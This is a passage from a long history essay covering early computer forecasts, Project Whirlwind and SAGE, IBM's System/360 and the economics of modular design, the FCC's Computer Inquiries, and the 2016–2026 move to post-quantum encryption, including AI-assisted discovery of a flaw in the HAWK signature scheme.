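Computers became one of the main uses of the transistors that AT&T's licensees made, but around 1950 few people thought the world would need many computers. Vivian Bowden joined the British electrical firm Ferranti that year, as it was finishing one of the first computers built for sale. He went to see Douglas Hartree, a physicist who knew more about calculating machines than almost anyone in the country. Hartree told him that the three computers then under construction, in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester, could do all the calculations Britain would ever need. *Three digital computers* (Landau, 2008) quotes this account from a lecture Bowden gave in 1969. Bowden added that Hartree told the story of his own mistake for the rest of his life. Britain had about 200 computers outside defence by the end of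 1960 and about 4,000 by the end of 1968, according to Hansard.

Hartree was thinking of scientific calculation. But according to *Douglas Hartree*, he had also put the catering company J. Lyons in touch with the Cambridge team, and this led to LEO, the first computer to do office work.

Accounts of two more famous forecasts are unreliable. Thomas Watson of IBM supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers, but the IEEE Computer Society calls the remark "probably apocryphal". *An Unclear View of the Future* repeats a story that Howard Aiken, who built early computers at Harvard, said six would be enough for the whole United States. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, found that Aiken did once say one or two would be enough, but only for one special kind of work.

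IBM's actual forecast was also low. Its staff took the plans for the 701, its first large electronic computer, to 20 likely customers. They expected five orders and got 18. When the machine proved expensive to make, IBM doubled the rent and customers still paid, according to History of Computer Communications.

Some engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) expected far more. Forrester, Boyd and colleagues (1948), in *Forecast for Military Systems Using Electronic Digital Computers*, estimated that the armed forces would need fifteen years and $2 billion to bring digital systems into use for air traffic control, missile interception, gunnery, logistics and scientific research. They suggested starting with four years of work for $65 million, about 3 per cent of the total, after which the government could judge whether the rest was worth doing. They had not yet finished their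 own computer, Whirlwind, and the Navy was losing patience with its cost.

### A flight trainer without a cockpit

Whirlwind began in 1944 as a flight trainer. Captain Luis de Florez of the Navy wanted a single machine that instructors could set to behave like any warplane, instead of a separate trainer for each model. MIT's aeronautical engineers wanted to use it to test new aircraft designs before anyone built them. Another naval officer called it "essentially a physicist's dream and an engineer's nightmare" (Redmond and Smith, 1975, *Project Whirlwind*). The Navy considered about 25 companies before it gave the work to MIT.

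Jay Forrester, a young engineer at MIT, first planned an analogue computer, which represents quantities as voltages or the rotation of shafts. Shafts would have responded too slowly to give the pilot a realistic feel, and engineers would have had to rewire the machine for each new set of equations. In the autumn of 1945 Perry Crawford, who was about to leave MIT for the Navy, suggested a digital computer, which works on numbers one step at a time. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, was not yet in operation.

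A flight trainer has to respond while the pilot is still moving the controls. Handling the 16 binary digits of a number one after another would have been too slow, so Forrester's group designed Whirlwind to handle them all at once. A computer fast enough for a trainer could also keep up with ships, missiles or aircraft. By January 1946 Forrester was suggesting such uses to the Navy, and in 1947 he and his colleague Robert Everett wrote two reports on using computers against submarines. The group abandoned the trainer's cockpit in 1948.

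### The Navy's mathematicians

In 1946 the project passed to the new Office of Naval Research (ONR), and its Mathematics Branch, under Mina Rees, gradually took control. The mathematicians there wanted a calculator. They kept asking why Whirlwind cost so much more than the computer that John von Neumann was building at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Rees thought most visitors to MIT found "too much talk and not enough machine". Forrester made matters worse by treating money as secondary to speed. The main sums, from Redmond and Smith, were:

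| Date | Decision | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 1944 | Preliminary study of the trainer | about $75,000 |
| 1946 | Navy contract for the digital design, to June 1948 | $1,194,420 |
| Spring 1949 | ONR budget for the year to June 1950 | about $750,000 |
| December 1949 | Forrester's request for the year to June 1951 | $1,150,000 |
| March 1950 | ONR's limit for that year, later raised to $280,000 | $250,000 |
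| March 1950 | Air Force offer for that year | about $500,000 |

In December 1949 a Defense Department panel reviewed thirteen computers that the armed forces were paying for. Whirlwind would cost $3 million, or $3.75 million with its early research, while most of the others would cost less than $700,000 each. The panel advised the Navy to stop funding Whirlwind unless someone found a "suitable end use" for it. Whirlwind was the nearest thing the armed forces had to a real-time computer, which is one fast enough to control events as they happen. In the same report the panel complained that the armed forces were doing too little work on real-time computing.

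ONR did not want to scrap Whirlwind. The head of its computer branch called Forrester's budget "fantastic", but he wanted the machine working in 1951 at a much lower cost. An ONR scientist in Boston cited Raytheon's Hurricane computer as a better and cheaper project. Within a year, a Navy official recommended ending Raytheon's contract because the company could not meet its schedule or cost estimate.

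### Lunch with an Air Force adviser

The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, several years earlier than American planners expected. George Valley, an MIT physicist, chaired an Air Force committee on air defence. Each defence area had its own radar, and people had to collect and interpret the reports by hand. Valley needed a way to combine information from many radars in time to intercept a bomber.

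In January 1950 Valley happened to meet a colleague, Jerome Wiesner, who suggested that he look at Forrester's computer. Valley and Forrester had lunch on 27 January, and Forrester gave him the submarine reports of 1947. Three days later Valley brought other members of his committee to see the machine.

On the morning of 6 March, MIT's leaders agreed with ONR that Whirlwind would have to manage on $250,000 for the coming year. That afternoon Valley proposed that the Air Force add $500,000. He had already told Forrester in February that the Air Force might pay the whole cost if necessary. The money arrived in November, after the Korean War had begun.

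### Magnetic cores and SAGE

Whirlwind's weakest part was its memory, which stored digits as spots of electric charge inside special tubes that were expensive and unreliable. In the spring of 1949 Forrester saw an advertisement for Deltamax, a magnetic material made by Arnold Engineering. He began testing small rings of it that June.

Each ring, or core, can be magnetised in either of two directions, so it can store a 0 or a 1. Forrester planned to thread the cores on a grid of wires. The current in one wire was too weak to reverse a core, but two such currents together were strong enough. The computer could therefore change one core without changing the others by sending current through the two wires that crossed at that core.

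MIT installed core memory in Whirlwind in 1953. The Air Force then tested a trial system named after Cape Cod, in which radars could send data to the computer over telephone lines. According to Wikipedia's *Whirlwind (computer)*, the first tests, in September 1953, used only simulated data, and later ones used real bombers and interceptors. The Air Force could instead choose a rival air-defence system called ADIS. Rozee (2015), in *The Air Force Goes Digital*, thinks the choice between the two systems mattered greatly for the future of both MIT and digital computing.

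The Air Force chose MIT's system, SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), and IBM won the contract to build its computers. The first SAGE centre opened in 1958 and the network was complete by about 1963. By then intercontinental missiles, which SAGE could not stop, were replacing bombers as the main threat. Estimates of SAGE's total cost run from $4 billion to $12 billion.

SAGE was more useful as a source of technology. Core memory remained the standard main memory for computers until the 1970s. Operators could point a light-sensitive "gun" at a spot on Whirlwind's screen to give the computer information, an early form of interactive computing. IBM drew on its SAGE experience to build a reservation system for American Airlines. Kenneth Olsen, a Whirlwind engineer, co-founded Digital Equipment Corporation, which sold small interactive computers.

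### Was it luck?

Rees later said of Forrester's group, "They were lucky," and much of the evidence supports her. Nobody at ONR was funding Whirlwind in case the country needed a new air-defence system, and Forrester had no control over the Soviet test or Valley's meeting with Wiesner.

But Forrester had made this luck more likely. He had spent three years looking for military uses for Whirlwind, and in March 1949 he had taken an Air Force contract to study air traffic control. Valley could see a partly working machine and read a detailed account of a similar problem at sea.

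The way the military funded computers also helped, though nobody had designed it to keep options open. The Army, Navy and Air Force each paid for their own computers. The Defense Department panel considered this wasteful and wanted a central body that could deny money to any project it did not approve. Under that system Whirlwind might well have ended in early 1950, because the panel could see no use for it. Valley saw a use for it because he had a problem the panel did not have, not because he was a better judge of computers.

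Without the Air Force, ONR would probably have kept the computer running for scientific calculations and small Navy projects. Its $280,000 was enough for only about four and a half months of Forrester's spending, so he would have had to lose most of his staff. An air-defence system would have been harder to build, but not immediately impossible.

Separate funders can also keep bad projects going, and Redmond and Smith's study of one success cannot show how often that happened. They wrote it with a grant from the MITRE Corporation, which grew out of the SAGE project. But they give the critics' case at length and accept that Whirlwind would probably have ended as scrap if it had lost its funding.

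### Seven families of computers

IBM learned to make core memory in quantity through its work on SAGE, and this made its own products go out of date faster. According to the Computer History Museum, IBM's 705 business computer, which used core memory, made the 702 obsolete after a year. By the early 1960s IBM had seven families of computers that could not run one another's programs (Evans 1983, *Introduction to the SPREAD Report*). A customer who outgrew a small machine had to rewrite every program for a larger one, and so might as well consider a rival's machine. IBM had to write software, train salesmen and stock parts for each family.

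Some IBM engineers wanted to add another set of machines, the 8000 series. Bob Evans, a development manager, persuaded his superiors to cancel it, then chose Frederick Brooks to lead the replacement. Network Computing's *IBM's Gamble In The 60's Continues To Reap Rewards* describes the choice as a surprise. In November 1961 a task force called SPREAD began planning the new line. Its members worked in a motel to avoid distractions, according to the Computer History Museum's *Re-Imagining the Computer*.

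Their report, *Processor Products*, dated 28 December 1961, recommended one family of compatible processors to replace all those IBM sold. The same program would run on small and large models, so a customer could start with a small one and move to a larger one later without rewriting its programs. IBM would also no longer have to guess how many business and scientific customers to expect, because the same machines would serve both.

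The models were compatible because each had to carry out the same fixed list of instructions in the same way, though engineers could build the circuits differently. In most models, internal code called microcode translated each instruction into steps that suited the hardware, while some of the fastest models carried out the instructions directly in their circuits. IBM also used microcode to let some models run programs written for its older computers. This mattered because in December 1963 Honeywell had announced a computer designed to take over programs written for IBM's popular 1401.

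IBM announced System/360 on 7 April 1964, with six models, the fastest about fifty times as fast as the slowest. The project cost about $5 billion, more than the company's revenue in 1964. Most of the money went on factories and on machines that IBM would rent out. Thomas Watson Jr., who had succeeded his father as head of the company, later called the project "the biggest, riskiest decision I ever made", according to IBM's history of the system.

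### The software that nearly sank it

The hardware was difficult to make, and the operating system was harder. An operating system manages a computer's memory, files and attached equipment while other programs run. IBM had planned one operating system, OS/360, for the whole family. It had to work on machines of very different sizes and run several programs at once, and few people had experience writing such software.

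More than a thousand people worked on OS/360 at its peak. It was late, it needed more memory than planned, and the first versions were slow and full of errors. The software cost about $500 million, several times the original budget. Brooks, who managed it, concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the new people need training and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with.

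OS/360 did not fit on the smaller machines, so IBM wrote simpler operating systems for them. Customers who moved from one operating system to another still had to make changes, though far fewer than before 1964. IBM was also short of cash in 1965 and 1966 and had to sell new shares, but orders were strong enough for it to get through the shortage. Its revenue rose from $3.2 billion in 1964 to $7.5 billion in 1970.

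### Other companies' disk drives

IBM used a standard connection between its processors and equipment such as tape and disk drives. It did this to simplify its own products, but other companies could build equipment for the same connection. According to The Innovation Show's summary of an argument by Carliss Baldwin, an economist at Harvard Business School, once a design has formal rules, people who had no part in creating it can make compatible parts.

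In 1964 RCA announced computers that could run many System/360 programs, but it lost heavily and left the computer business in 1971. By the late 1960s firms such as Telex and Memorex were selling drives that customers could plug into a System/360 in place of IBM's. Former IBM engineers helped design them. Gene Amdahl, one of the System/360's chief designers, left IBM in 1970 to make compatible processors.

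Customers got cheaper equipment and a choice of suppliers. IBM responded to the new companies by cutting prices and changing its products and lease terms, and several competitors sued. The new companies benefited computing, but the SPREAD group had not been asked to bring them about, and IBM did not want many of them.

### The value of being able to change one part

Baldwin and her colleague Kim Clark developed a way to value this kind of modular design, in which engineers can change one part without redesigning the others, as long as the new part follows the shared rules. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) treats each new version of a part as an option. The owner can adopt it if it is better and otherwise keep the old one.

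Suppose a firm redesigns a whole computer. The gain *X* compared with the old design follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *s*, so the new design is as likely to be worse as better. If the firm had to adopt every redesign, it would gain nothing on average. If it can discard the bad ones, the average gain is

E[max(*X*, 0)] = *s* / √(2π) ≈ 0.4*s*

Now divide the computer into *j* independent modules, with the same total variance. Each module has a variance of *s*²/*j* and a standard deviation of *s*/√*j*, so the option to redesign it is worth 0.4*s*/√*j*. For all *j* modules the value is

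*j* × 0.4*s* / √*j* = 0.4*s*√*j*

If *s* is $10 million, redesigning the whole computer is worth $4 million on average. With four modules, each redesign is worth $2 million, for a total of $8 million. The extra value comes from cases where some redesigns succeed and others fail. If a firm's new disk drive is better than the old one but its new processor is worse, it can keep the new drive and the old processor, whereas with a single design it would have to take both new parts or neither.

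A firm can also make several attempts at the same module and keep the best. One attempt is worth about 0.4 of the module's standard deviation and two independent attempts about 0.68, so the second adds less than the first. *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* applies the same reasoning to any uncertain process whose results the owner can rank and choose between. Modularity lets the firm make its second attempt on the part that most needs improving.

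The square-root result depends on strong assumptions. The gains from the modules must be independent and additive. If all the modules succeeded or failed together, dividing the design would add nothing. The firm must also be able to tell which version of a module is better before committing to it, and the new module must work with all the old ones.

The formula leaves out costs as well. Let each redesign cost *c*, and let *A* be the cost of creating the modular design in the first place. The net value is

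0.4*s*√*j* − *jc* − *A*

If *s* is $10 million and *c* is $500,000, sixteen modules are worth $8 million before subtracting *A*. A single block is worth $3.5 million and needs no modular design, so modularity is worth paying for only if *A* is below $4.5 million. With 64 modules, the redesigns would be worth $32 million and cost the same amount, leaving no gain even if *A* were zero.

Clark and Baldwin include these costs in their full model, along with a module's visibility, meaning how much other modules depend on its details. Changing a highly visible module is expensive because many other parts must change too. OS/360 was such a module, and IBM could not have overcome this difficulty simply by paying for several versions. Much of the cost of writing OS/360 probably belongs in *A*, since customers needed it before they could benefit from a compatible family.

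Modular designs can also perform worse than designs whose parts engineers fit closely together. The usual advice, according to *Modularity and Innovation* (2004), is to choose modularity when flexibility and rapid innovation matter more than overall performance. The first System/360 models were slower than Control Data's incompatible 6600 at the hardest scientific work, and IBM had to design a special model, the 91, to compete with it. The value in the formula is also the total for everyone. Makers of compatible drives and their customers took part of that value, so a firm considering only its own profits would invest less in modular design than the formula suggests.

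### The parts IBM could not easily change

IBM could add many improvements without breaking old programs. *IBM System/360* mentions a two-processor version of the Model 65 and the Model 85's cache, a small, fast memory that held frequently used data. But the rules that let engineers change the modules were hard to revise, as was the frequency of the current at Niagara.

System/360 used 24-bit memory addresses, which allowed for about 16.8 million bytes of memory. This seemed enormous in 1964, when the smallest model came with about 8,000 bytes. By the early 1980s large customers needed more. IBM had stored each address in a 32-bit space, but it could not simply start using the eight spare bits because programmers had used them for other purposes. It had to support both the old and new address formats.

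An unexpected use, time-sharing, caused trouble much sooner. Time-sharing lets many people at separate terminals use one computer at the same time. MIT researchers developing it in the early 1960s wanted hardware that could move programs around in memory automatically, which the original System/360 lacked. In 1964 MIT chose a General Electric computer instead, and Bell Laboratories soon joined the project. IBM announced the Model 67, with the missing hardware, in August 1965, but its time-sharing software was late and unreliable, and few customers used it.

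## The FCC's Computer Inquiries, 1966–1986: where computing met the telephone network

People who shared a computer in the 1960s often reached it by telephone line. A stockbroker in one city could look up prices on a machine in another, and a bank could rent out its computer when it was idle. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated interstate telephone service, including its prices, under the Communications Act of 1934, but nobody regulated data processing.

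In November 1966 the FCC opened an inquiry into how computing and the telephone network should fit together, followed by a second in 1976 and a third in 1985. Many lawyers credit the resulting rules with making the commercial internet possible, but some of the FCC's less famous decisions about telephone contracts probably mattered as much.

### Three thousand pages of comments

Bernard Strassburg, the FCC official in charge of telephone regulation, thought the commissioners needed to learn about computers. According to History of Computer Communications, he arranged a series of lectures for them, including one by the network pioneer Paul Baran. In October 1966 Strassburg told computer professionals that three questions were unresolved: who could compete in which business, what lines should cost and how to keep data private.

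Message switching was especially awkward. Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries*, explains that people had begun to leave messages for one another on shared computers. This did the same job as a Western Union telegram, which the FCC regulated, but was cheaper. Telephone companies also wanted to sell the spare off-peak capacity of their large computers, which would put them in competition with data firms that depended on their lines.

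According to Dunn (1969), in *Policy Issues Presented by the Interdependence of Computer and Communications Services*, the FCC received more than 3,000 pages of responses from over sixty organisations. It hired the Stanford Research Institute to analyse them. Blevins (2016), in *The FCC and the "Pre-Internet"*, reviewed the filings and found that most were about the telephone network itself. Calls had a three-minute minimum charge, though looking up a share price took seconds. Leased lines carried either about 2,000 bits a second or 50,000, with nothing in between. Telephone companies limited how customers could share a leased line and banned them from reselling it. On the public network, customers had to rent the telephone company's modem, the device that lets a computer send data over a telephone line.

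The FCC left these complaints out of its inquiry and dealt with them in separate cases, where the comments became evidence. In May 1968 MCI, which wanted to build a microwave link between Chicago and St Louis to compete with AT&T, asked the FCC to take official notice of the comments. The FCC approved MCI's link in 1969, let other specialised carriers into the market in 1971 and ended the remaining bans on sharing and resale in 1976. It cited the comments in both the 1971 and 1976 decisions. By 1976 AT&T had cut its minimum charge to one minute.

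### Carterfone

AT&T's tariff, the published terms on which it sold service, banned customers from connecting any device the company had not supplied. Thomas Carter, a Texan, had been selling such a device, the Carterfone, since 1959. A user put the telephone handset in its cradle, and it linked the call to a two-way radio, so a caller could talk to someone out on a ranch or an oil field. Carter had sold about 3,500 by 1966. He sued AT&T under antitrust law, and the court sent the question of the tariff to the FCC.

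The FCC's hearing examiner found the Carterfone useful and harmless but wanted to keep the general ban because he feared harm to the network. The commissioners disagreed, and *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) held that the ban was unlawful because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. The commissioners struck down the ban for every device so that other manufacturers would not each have to bring a case. Telephone companies could still exclude harmful equipment and set reasonable technical standards.

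AT&T had argued that outside suppliers would resist any improvement to the network that made their equipment obsolete. The FCC answered that the company could revise its standards, and that owners would then have to rebuild their devices or stop using them. That requirement would have been much harder to enforce against millions of modems than against the few thousand Carterfones that existed then.

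AT&T and some states still restricted what customers could connect to the network after the decision. According to a later FCC order, AT&T's next tariff required customers to rent a protective device to go between their equipment and the line, and it reserved dialling equipment for the telephone company. Some state regulators kept enforcing their own bans. In 1975 the FCC wrote its own connection standards, known as Part 68. Telephone companies had to accept a device once its manufacturer had shown that it would not harm the network, for instance by putting too much voltage on the line. Federal courts upheld the FCC's authority over the states in 1976 and 1977.

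Part 68 limited the harm a device could cause and left its design to the manufacturer, as Britain's alkali law did with its limit on acid gas. Blevins quotes a trade association as saying that hundreds of companies were making modems, terminals and storage devices by 1979.

### Computer I: the main purpose of a service

The first inquiry ended in 1971, when the FCC decided to keep regulating communications and leave data processing unregulated. It classed services that combined the two as "hybrid" and would decide case by case which part was the main one. A hotel booking system that also let clerks message each other would probably have counted as data processing, while a message service that also kept records would probably have counted as communications.

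A telephone company with revenue above $1 million could sell data processing only through a separate company with its own equipment, accounts and directors. The FCC called this "maximum separation" and intended it to stop a carrier from selling computing below cost and recovering the loss from telephone customers, who had no other provider. The rule changed little at first because the 1956 decree already kept AT&T out of data processing, and GTE, another large telephone company, had moved its data business into a separate unit in 1967.

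These definitions assumed a central computer with simple terminals at the far end of a line. The microprocessor, invented in 1971, made it possible to put computing power in the terminal. In 1974 AT&T introduced a terminal called the Dataspeed 40, which had little processing ability but felt to its user much like a computer. IBM objected that it was data processing equipment and that the decree barred AT&T from selling it. The FCC eventually allowed the terminal as incidental to communications, but the dispute had shown that its definitions did not work for a device that did both data processing and communications.

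Cannon writes that applications about hybrid services flooded the FCC, but Blevins found only two cases in the first six years, both about services from regulated carriers. He also found that many firms wanted to keep the hybrid class because it was flexible enough that a little communication would not make them public utilities.

Two cases are a poor measure of the rule's harm, though, because they leave out services that nobody dared to offer. One commenter told the FCC that uncertainty had held back computer messaging. According to a contemporary account quoted in History of Computer Communications, anyone who sold members of the public access to the ARPA network, the Defense Department's research network and the forerunner of the internet, would have had to operate as a regulated carrier.

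### Computer II: basic and enhanced services

The FCC opened its second inquiry in 1976. The first new definitions it proposed, in 1979, were worse than the old ones. They sorted services into "basic voice", "basic non-voice" and "enhanced non-voice", and the FCC later admitted that commenters had criticised every part of the scheme.

The final decision of 1980 was simpler. A basic service only carried the customer's information from one place to another, and any service that offered more was enhanced. A telephone call or a leased line was basic, while an electronic mailbox or a database that customers could search was enhanced. The FCC regulated basic services and left enhanced ones alone, though it said it had the power to step in later.

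This line was easier to apply because the FCC had to define only the simple services. It no longer had to decide whether a new service was mostly computing or mostly communication, since any new service more complicated than those was unregulated by default. Britain's Alkali Act of 1906 had used a similar catch-all for the opposite purpose, to keep new ways of making acid under inspection.

Telephone lines stayed regulated. A telephone company that sold enhanced services had to offer competitors the underlying transmission on the same terms, a duty called unbundling. AT&T also had to sell enhanced services through a separate subsidiary. The FCC initially required this of GTE too, but later exempted it. According to The IT Law Wiki, the FCC also stopped regulating telephones, modems and other equipment on customers' premises, with a deadline of 1 January 1983 for new equipment. A federal appeals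 court upheld the decision in 1982.

Blevins argues that the FCC was trying to help AT&T as much as restrain it. The "enhanced" category covered both communications and data processing, so AT&T could say that it was still in the communications business and within the 1956 decree. Several commissioners welcomed the prospect of AT&T entering new markets, and competitors complained that the FCC was in effect repealing the decree. The evidence for this motive is good, so protecting small data firms, for which the rule was later praised, was probably not the FCC's only aim.

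### Computer III: access rules instead of subsidiaries

The next difficulty came from protocols, the rules computers follow when they exchange data. Different makes of computer used different protocols, so a network that connected them often had to convert one into another. The FCC generally counted conversion as an enhanced service because it changed the form of the data, even though a customer might think of it as plain transmission. A telephone company under the separation rule therefore could not simply build conversion into its network.

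By then the rule also covered the regional Bell companies, which took over AT&T's local telephone business when an antitrust settlement broke up the company in 1984. Companies could apply for waivers, and the FCC learned from these applications where the rule was causing trouble. An FCC notice of January 1986 describes an application from Bell Atlantic to offer protocol conversion without a separate subsidiary.

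In its third decision, later that year, the FCC kept the distinction between basic and enhanced services but let AT&T and the Bell companies sell both from one business if they followed rules on access. Each company had to give competitors connections comparable to those its own enhanced services used. Eventually it would also have to divide its network's functions into parts that anyone could buy separately, a plan called open network architecture. The companies filed their plans on 1 February 1988 but had not yet carried them out when the FCC next reported on them.

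Separate subsidiaries duplicated staff and equipment, but they made favouritism fairly easy to spot, because a subsidiary had to buy its lines openly, like any competitor. Under the access rules, regulators instead had to look inside a single company for small differences in price, quality or delay. In 1990 a federal appeals court overturned the decision, partly because the FCC had not justified giving up the subsidiaries. The same court rejected part of a revised version in 1994, and the proceedings continued for years.

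The FCC wrote in 1986, in a passage Cannon quotes, that it had dealt with these questions "on a virtually continuous basis" for twenty years. No statute set the timing of its reviews. The FCC reopened its rules when a competitor complained or a carrier asked for an exception, which suited a field where nobody could predict when the next important device would appear. But the first two inquiries took more than four years each, and the method favoured those who could afford to take part, such as IBM, the airlines and the banks, which all had lawyers in Washington.

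### Did the rules make room for the internet?

Cannon calls the inquiries "a necessary precondition for the success of the Internet". Computer networks depended on telephone lines, and the companies that owned the lines had reasons to favour their own services. The FCC restrained those companies and left computer networks free of utility regulation. In the early 1990s, someone could start selling internet access by renting ordinary telephone lines and buying modems from any manufacturer, without an FCC licence or the telephone company's approval.

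The FCC also helped enhanced services by exempting them from the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid local telephone companies to connect calls. It proposed ending the exemption in 1987 but dropped the idea the next year. Many American households paid a flat monthly rate for local calls, so they could stay online for hours at no extra cost. By the late 1990s, thousands of firms were selling dial-up access.

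Oxman (1999), in a working paper for the FCC, gives more weight to the agency's decision not to regulate data services, while Cannon stresses its rules for the telephone companies. Oxman thanks Cannon as an FCC colleague, so both favourable accounts come from people who had worked at the agency. Cannon is more modest in his abstract than in his introduction, concluding in the abstract that the FCC may not have "invented the Internet" but certainly contributed to its success.

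Blevins thinks even this gives the inquiries too much credit. Data services grew quickly in the 1970s, before the basic and enhanced categories existed, and he attributes that growth to Carterfone, MCI and the end of the bans on sharing and resale. Equal access to a line would have been of little use to a firm that could not attach its own modem or resell what it rented. He thinks the first inquiry mattered mostly because it collected complaints that the FCC then used elsewhere.

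This is convincing for the 1970s but less so for the commercial internet, which came a decade after the 1980 decision. Blevins accepts that the rules may have mattered more in the later period, but points out that their effect is hard to separate from that of the 1984 break-up. The settlement barred the regional Bell companies from selling information services until 1991 and forbade them to discriminate against competitors. Personal computers were also getting cheaper, and the federal government had paid for the ARPA network and a successor. No one can therefore show that the rules were necessary. But they clearly made it cheaper and less risky to start an internet company, and the FCC did not need to foresee the internet to write them.

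### When the wire and the service came from one company

Cable companies began selling fast internet access in the late 1990s over wires they owned. The FCC had never regulated them as telephone carriers. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 had ended the restrictions that dated from the 1956 decree and the 1984 settlement, according to AEI's *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (2026). It kept the 1980 distinction under new names, "telecommunications service" and "information service", but did not specify which category cable internet belonged to.

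Cable companies and independent internet providers both appealed to Computer II in their dispute over cable internet. The cable companies compared their product to an enhanced service, which the FCC had left unregulated. The independent providers pointed to the duty to sell transmission to competitors. In 2002 the FCC sided with the cable companies and classed cable internet as a single information service. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in 2005, and the FCC then exempted the telephone companies' broadband from the duty to sell transmission to competitors as well.

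Blevins thinks the cable companies misread the history, because everyone in 1980 assumed the lines would stay regulated. He is right about that assumption, but the FCC had regulated the lines because AT&T had a monopoly. Cannon made a similar argument to Blevins's, and Free State Foundation (2009), a think tank that favours deregulation, replied that broadband companies no longer had that kind of market power. Whether they do probably varies from place to place, since a town with only one fast network has much the same problem as the data firms of 1966.

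The FCC moved broadband into the regulated category in 2015. In a draft order, the FCC (2017) blamed the 2015 rules for two years of falling investment, and it reversed the change later that year. It returned broadband to the regulated category in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck that decision down in January 2025. The judges held that the text of the 1996 Act made broadband an information service, and that they no longer had to defer to the FCC's interpretation. Under that ruling, only Congress could change the line between the two categories, which the FCC itself had drawn in 1980.

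## Encryption standards and AI-found mathematics, 2016–2026

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets encryption standards for the US government, can replace a standard without a new law, unlike the FCC with its broadband categories. In 2016 it began preparing to replace some of its most widely used standards because it was worried that quantum computers could break them, although nobody had yet built one large enough to be useful.

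In 2026, before the expected threat arrived, researchers using AI models found weaknesses in some of the older encryption and a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The attack did not break the new standards, one of which browsers and messaging apps were already using.

### What lattice encryption is for

Public-key encryption lets a browser and a bank's computer agree on a secret key over a line that anyone might be tapping. Most websites have relied on RSA, which an attacker could break by finding the prime factors of a very large number, or on elliptic curves, whose security depends on another problem in number theory. In 1994 Peter Shor of Bell Laboratories showed that a large quantum computer could solve both problems quickly.

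Lattice encryption does the same job with a problem that should be hard even for a quantum computer. The owner of a secret list of numbers, *s*, publishes a table of numbers *A* and a list *b*, where

*b* = *As* + *e* (mod *q*)

Here *e* is a list of small random errors, and "mod *q*" means keeping only the remainder after division by *q*. Anyone could work out *s* with school algebra if there were no errors, but each step of the algebra magnifies them until the answer is useless. Finding *s* then amounts to finding the nearest point in a lattice, a regular grid in hundreds of dimensions.

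A table of unrelated numbers makes encryption slow and the keys large. FrodoKEM, which NIST passed over, has public keys of about 9,600 bytes. ML-KEM, which NIST chose, fills its table in a repeating pattern and needs only 800 bytes at the same security level, but an attacker might also be able to exploit the pattern.

### The competition

NIST invited anyone to submit a design or attack the designs of others. It had chosen an earlier standard, AES, in the same way. It also needed to rebuild trust, because in 2014 it had withdrawn a random-number generator after leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, had planted a weakness in it.

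Sixty-nine designs entered the first round of NIST's selection process for quantum-resistant cryptography, and some failed very late. In February 2022 a researcher used a laptop to break the smallest version of Rainbow, one of seven finalists, in a weekend. That summer two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core, weeks after NIST had moved it into a fourth round.

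The first three standards came out in August 2024, according to NCCoE's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA is for digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message or a piece of software. Both use structured lattices. The third, SLH-DSA, is a slower signature scheme that doesn't use lattices.

That left key agreement without an alternative to lattices. In March 2025 NIST chose a backup, HQC, based on the error-correcting codes that let a receiver repair a garbled message. Its keys are nearly three times as large as ML-KEM's, and its encrypted messages nearly six times. Few people would use HQC unless ML-KEM were broken, so its main value is as an option. NIST expected to finish the standard in 2027, and on that schedule it was not ready when the news came in late 2026.

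A backup encryption scheme is most useful if it is unlikely to fail at the same time as the main one. If each had a 5 per cent chance of being broken within ten years, independently of the other, the chance of losing both would be 0.25 per cent. Independence is more plausible when the schemes rely on different mathematics, though AI makes it somewhat less so because researchers can use one new model to attack both in the same month.

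NIST also kept looking for more signature schemes, and in the summer of 2026 an attack found with AI weakened one of the candidates. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used its AI model to find the attack on HAWK, a lattice design that had passed two rounds of review. HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the public announcement, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum, though Anthropic had shown them the attack in June. No one was using HAWK yet, so the damage was small.

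### Building systems so that the algorithm can change

A new encryption standard helps only if people can install it. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines crypto-agility as the ability to replace an encryption algorithm in software, hardware and networks while keeping them secure and running.

Web connections already work partly this way. A browser sends the server a list of the methods it supports, and the server picks one. Engineers can add a new method to both sides and delete the old one later. But while the old method remains on the list, an attacker may be able to trick the two computers into using it.

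Many systems are less flexible. A common elliptic-curve key takes up 32 bytes, while a key for the middle version of ML-KEM takes 1,184. A program that reserved exactly 32 bytes needs a redesign, much as programs written for System/360's 24-bit addresses did when IBM's customers needed more memory. Some devices have the old algorithm built permanently into a chip. Replacement may be slow even after a weakness is known. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, a method for fingerprinting files, was weaker than intended, and NIST's deadline for removing the last of it is the end of 2030.

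The delay matters more for encryption than for most products, because an eavesdropper can record messages now and decrypt them years later. The mathematician Michele Mosca put the problem as a sum. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years it takes to change systems, and *z* the years until someone can break the old encryption. Some data will be exposed if

*x* + *y* > *z*

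A hospital that must protect records for 20 years and needs five years to change systems is relying on its old encryption to resist attack for 25. It can't know how long that encryption will remain secure, and it can't do much about how long the records must be protected. Crypto-agility, the ability to replace encryption algorithms easily, reduces the time needed to change systems.

NIST published its timetable on 27 October 2026 in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). The timetable deprecates RSA and elliptic curves after 2030, meaning people may still use them but should be moving away (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives 2035 as the final date, with earlier federal targets of 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for signatures. NIST said 37 days after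 publishing the timetable that it would shorten it.

### The lattice papers

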